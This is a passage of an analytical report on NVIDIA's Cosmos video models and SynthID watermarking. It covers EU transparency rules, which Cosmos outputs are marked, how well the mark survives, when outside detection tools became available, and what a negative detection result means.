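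The European Commission also published a voluntary Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content on 10 June 2026. Companies that sign can rely on its measures to show that they comply with the law. Those that don't must show that their own methods are adequate, and the market surveillance authorities of different countries will judge them individually.

The code requires more than NVIDIA promised in 2025. According to *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, signatories must combine several layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata. A SynthID watermark alone would not be enough. But the code does not fully solve the auditing problem. In a revised version of their paper, Nemecek and colleagues write that providers will test their marks with their own methods until common benchmarks exist.

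Google announced on 24 July 2026 that it was signing. PPC Land (2026) described the announcement, a post by Massin, as openly critical of the EU's rules in places. The European Commission's (2026) list of signatories, updated on 18 November, has 266 organisations, including Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not NVIDIA. Of the five SynthID partners named in Massin's post, only OpenAI is on the list.

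NVIDIA broke no rule by not signing, and it may be complying with Article 50 in some other way. It could have signed even if it sees itself only as a model supplier, because the Commission also lets model developers sign the section on marking. NVIDIA has not publicly accepted the most detailed set of marking rules available, so a regulator that examines hosted Cosmos will have to judge its watermark on whatever evidence NVIDIA provides.

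## Which Cosmos videos are marked, whether the mark lasts, and who can check

The watermark's usefulness depends on how many Cosmos videos carry it, how well it survives editing and whether outsiders can check for it. NVIDIA's documentation covers most of the first point. There is less evidence on the other two, and nobody outside the two companies seems to have published a test on Cosmos videos.

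### Videos made on NVIDIA's servers

NVIDIA's clearest statement is about Cosmos3 Nano, a 16-billion-parameter version of Cosmos 3 that it hosts as a free trial. As of November 2026, NVIDIA states in the documentation that the images and videos the model returns carry a SynthID watermark and that no request setting can turn the watermark off. Uploading a few test clips to Google's detector would show whether this is true.

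In two of the service's seven modes, users also get a table of numbers describing how a robot or car moves. These numbers have no visual watermark, so if a data supplier sold them without the accompanying video, the buyer would have no mark to show that a model had generated them.

The service also accepts real photographs and recordings as input. If a developer uploads dashcam footage and asks for the same drive in snow, the resulting video carries the watermark even though it is based on a real drive.

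The evidence for other hosted models is weaker. NVIDIA's *cosmos-transfer2.5-2b*, the system card for an older model that turns one video into another, lists identity checks, usage monitoring, rate limits and human review as safety advantages of hosting, but does not mention SynthID there. The omission may mean nothing, because the list only gives examples and NVIDIA says on its page for Cosmos developers that SynthID marks API catalog videos in general. NVIDIA scheduled the hosted service for this model to close in mid-November 2026.

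### Downloaded models

The downloadable Cosmos weights do not include SynthID. Google's encoder adds the watermark to a finished video's pixels, so someone has to run it separately after Cosmos generates the video.

In the Transfer2.5 card, NVIDIA calls watermarking "typically the responsibility of the user" and encourages people to use open-source tools. A developer who follows this advice can't choose SynthID, because Google offers the image and video versions only to partners. The developer's clips would carry a different mark, which Google's detector wouldn't find.

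NVIDIA takes much the same position on Cosmos 3. The *Cosmos 3* model card on Hugging Face makes users responsible for guardrails and "other safety mechanisms" and doesn't mention a watermark. NVIDIA's developer setup guide, *Cosmos*, has no watermarking step either. Hugging Face counted 135,135 downloads of the 64-billion-parameter Cosmos3-Super in one month. Many were probably repeat or automated downloads, and the count doesn't show how many videos anyone made, but people are clearly using Cosmos without SynthID.

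It is less clear whether the downloadable NIM microservice adds the watermark. NVIDIA's system card for Cosmos3 Nano describes the watermark as part of the preview endpoint that NVIDIA hosts. However, the model's web page has a "Download NIM" link close to a description that includes "visual SynthID watermarking", so a reader could easily think that the microservice adds it too.

The documentation for the container itself doesn't mention a watermark. Its introduction lists the same four guardrails as NVIDIA's 2025 technical paper. NVIDIA also lists the processing steps for one of the older models, and the finished video comes straight after the safety checks and face blurring. NVIDIA's *Cosmos3 Generator* (2026), the catalog entry for the first Cosmos 3 container, doesn't mention a watermark either, nor does NVIDIA's *Cosmos3 NIM* (2026), the entry for a newer one that NVIDIA updated in August.

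NVIDIA probably didn't leave a component out of all these descriptions. It advertises the watermark prominently on the hosted service, and putting Google's encoder in the container would give a partner-only tool to anyone who downloaded the container. Someone with the right hardware could find out by generating a few dozen clips with the container and checking the unedited files for the watermark. If the container adds SynthID, nearly all of them should test positive.

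### Why NVIDIA gives the models away

NVIDIA could have marked every Cosmos video by keeping the models on its own servers. In the Transfer2.5 model card, it says it released them so that developers can retrain Cosmos on private data and build it into their own systems without depending on an outside service. It also says free downloads help groups that can't afford paid services. In a blog post on Cosmos 3, NVIDIA added that releasing the models, training scripts and datasets would make work on physical AI "more open and reproducible".

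Retraining is probably the best of these reasons, since NVIDIA expects developers to adapt Cosmos to their own machines. A company that builds warehouse robots would want to train Cosmos on footage from its own warehouses, and might not want to send that footage to NVIDIA. The hosted Nano service is no substitute because it is a trial that limits clips to 197 frames at 720p, or about eight seconds at the default frame rate.

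SynthID probably covers videos made by people who are trying Cosmos out and misses most of the serious use. NVIDIA acknowledges in the card that after a download it has "less visibility into how or where Cosmos is deployed" and fewer chances to enforce its policies. It has not published how many videos come from each route. Even a rough estimate would settle most of the argument about coverage.

NVIDIA could get more Cosmos videos marked without giving up open release. The code that people download could include an open-source watermark that is on by default. Some users would switch it off, but those who never changed the settings would produce marked videos.

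### What the licences require

NVIDIA released the 2025 Cosmos models under its Open Model License. *Cosmos Predict1 7B Video2World* includes the version dated 6 January 2025. NVIDIA warned on a model card that, under this licence, anyone who bypasses or weakens a safety guardrail "contained in the Model" automatically loses the right to use the model. *Cosmos Guardrail*, the documentation for those early models, also states that the guardrail "cannot be disabled".

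NVIDIA changed both policies with Cosmos 3. It chose OpenMDW-1.1, a Linux Foundation licence, and it treats the guardrails on downloaded models as optional in its setup guide. Turning them off therefore presumably does not end the user's licence.

The change has limited effect on watermarking because the old clause protected only safeguards that came with the model, and SynthID was never included. The clause also didn't require anyone to add a watermark. If NVIDIA had shipped one with the 2025 models, the clause might have discouraged people from removing it, and NVIDIA seems to have given up that deterrent with Cosmos 3. Separate NVIDIA terms cover the hosted trial and the NIM container.

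### How well the mark survives

NVIDIA advises users of the hosted service to keep the original file for provenance checks, because "re-encoding, resizing, and other editing may affect detection". Google sounds more confident in *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a help page for its Gemini app, where it writes that the mark will usually survive rescaling, recolouring and compression but may not survive many alterations. The two statements are compatible, mainly because neither company gives a number.

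NVIDIA's warning covers changes, such as re-encoding, that happen to almost every video online. The hosted service returns MP4 files compressed with VP9, a combination some players can't open. Converting a clip to a more common format re-encodes it, and social networks usually compress videos again on upload.

The same problem affects the use that suits Cosmos best, finding generated clips in training data. NVIDIA re-encoded all its own training videos into one format, according to its card for Transfer2.5. A developer who does the same should check for the watermark before re-encoding. Even then, many clips will have been compressed several times before the developer collected them.

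There is little independent evidence about SynthID on video. EBU Spotlight, a publication of the European Broadcasting Union, warned in September 2026 that heavy compression or editing could prevent detection, and reported that Google's detector had missed an altered copy of a Google-made image. One miss isn't enough to estimate a failure rate, but it shows that detection can fail despite Google's near-perfect results with still photographs.

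Deliberate attacks are a harder test than ordinary editing. In *VideoMarkBench*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) found serious weaknesses under such attacks in all four video watermarking methods they tested, none of which was SynthID. SynthID works differently from at least some of those methods, so the result can't be applied directly to it, but it is a reason to want evidence from Google before assuming that its video mark would do better.

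An independent test on Cosmos clips would show whether the mark survives ordinary sharing. A researcher could generate clips on the hosted service, post them on several platforms, download the copies and count how many the detector still recognised. The sample would have to be fairly large, because even if the detector found the mark in all of 20 copies, the true miss rate could be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). With 300 copies and no misses, the upper limit would be about 1%.

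The larger test would violate the public detector's ban on bulk checks. Google's Content Detection API is built for high volume, but as of May 2026 Google was previewing it with selected partners, including Shutterstock, Snap and Canva, according to InfoQ. A researcher would therefore probably need Google's permission to measure how well the watermark works.

### When outsiders could first check

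When NVIDIA and Google announced the Cosmos watermark in March 2025, no public tool could detect it. Google then made detection available in stages, and OpenAI added its own checker.

| Date | Tool | Who could use it | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May 2025 | SynthID Detector | Early testers, with a waitlist | Google-made content, with video detection to follow within weeks |
| 20 November 2025 | Gemini app | Gemini users | Google-made images |
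| Later | Gemini app | Gemini users | Google-made videos of up to 90 seconds |
| 19 May 2026 | OpenAI's checker | The public | OpenAI images, and audio from 31 July |
| 7 October 2026 | SynthID Detector | Anyone with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account | Content from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao |

The earliest confirmed date when outsiders could check a Cosmos video is 7 October 2026, more than 18 months after the announcement. That day, Kohli (2026) presented the detector as a way to find content from Google and its industry partners in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. Google DeepMind's product page, *Google SynthID*, names NVIDIA as one of those partners.

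Some early testers may have been able to check Cosmos videos sooner. In his May 2025 post, Kohli described the detector as a tool for content made with Google AI, but he also wrote about the Cosmos watermark and said it was important that partners could detect SynthID. He announced a partnership with GetReal Security, a content verification company, for that purpose. He didn't say whether GetReal or the testers could identify Cosmos clips.

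Outside observers didn't describe such a capability either. In June 2025, Thomson, Doyuran and Burgess wrote in *Google’s SynthID is the latest tool for catching AI-made content* that the system mainly worked on content from Google's own services. In September 2026, EBU Spotlight still described it as limited to Google-made material. Google could settle the date by saying when it added NVIDIA to the detector. An early tester who kept a dated result could also settle it.

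For most of the watermark's existence, the public had to rely on NVIDIA's statement that Cosmos videos were marked. A detector released in 2026 may still be able to read the watermark in a video made in 2025. It is unclear whether Google's detector can do this for the earliest hosted Cosmos clips, especially as NVIDIA never explained what watermark it used before SynthID. Anyone who saved an original clip from that period could find out by uploading it to the detector.

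A Google representative confirmed to Simons that people must log in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account to check files with the public detector. This is a minor nuisance for most people, but it excludes anyone who doesn't want one of those companies to know what they are investigating.

### What "no watermark found" means

On its help page, Google tells Gemini users that if the app finds no SynthID watermark, Google AI did not create or edit the file, although another company's AI may have. The claim about Google AI is too strong, because Google acknowledges on the same page that the watermark can become undetectable after many alterations, and that very simple images and very small edits may not carry a detectable mark.

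A negative result is even weaker evidence about whether Cosmos made a video. Suppose a journalist checks a video of a pile-up in fog and the detector finds nothing. Someone may have made the video with a downloaded copy of Cosmos, which never added SynthID. It may have come from the hosted service, but repeated compression made the mark unreadable or the fog left too little detail to hold one. The journalist may also have used the wrong tool, such as Gemini, which would find nothing even in an untouched clip from NVIDIA's servers.

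A rough calculation shows that the journalist learns little from a negative result. Suppose the video is equally likely to be a real recording or a Cosmos clip, a quarter of Cosmos clips come from the hosted service, and the detector finds 99% of those. A Cosmos clip would then test negative with probability 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.01, or about 75%, and a real recording would almost always test negative. A negative result would therefore lower the probability that Cosmos made the video from 50% to 0.7525 / (0.7525 + 1), or about 43%.

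Better detection would barely help rule out Cosmos, because the unmarked downloads matter far more than the mark's durability. If the detector found only 80% of marked clips, the probability that a clip came from Cosmos after a negative result would be 44% instead of 43%. If every Cosmos clip carried the mark and the detector found 99% of them, that probability would fall to about 1%. The one-quarter share of Cosmos clips that carry the mark is invented, and the true share could be much lower.

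Checking an unmarked clip requires other evidence, such as the original file, its metadata, the person who filmed it or other footage of the same event. NVIDIA also has a Synthetic Video Detector, intended for broadcasters, news agencies and content moderators, which looks for statistical traces that AI generation tends to leave and doesn't depend on watermarks. In principle it could flag a clip from a downloaded copy of Cosmos, although EBU Spotlight had mixed results with the demo.
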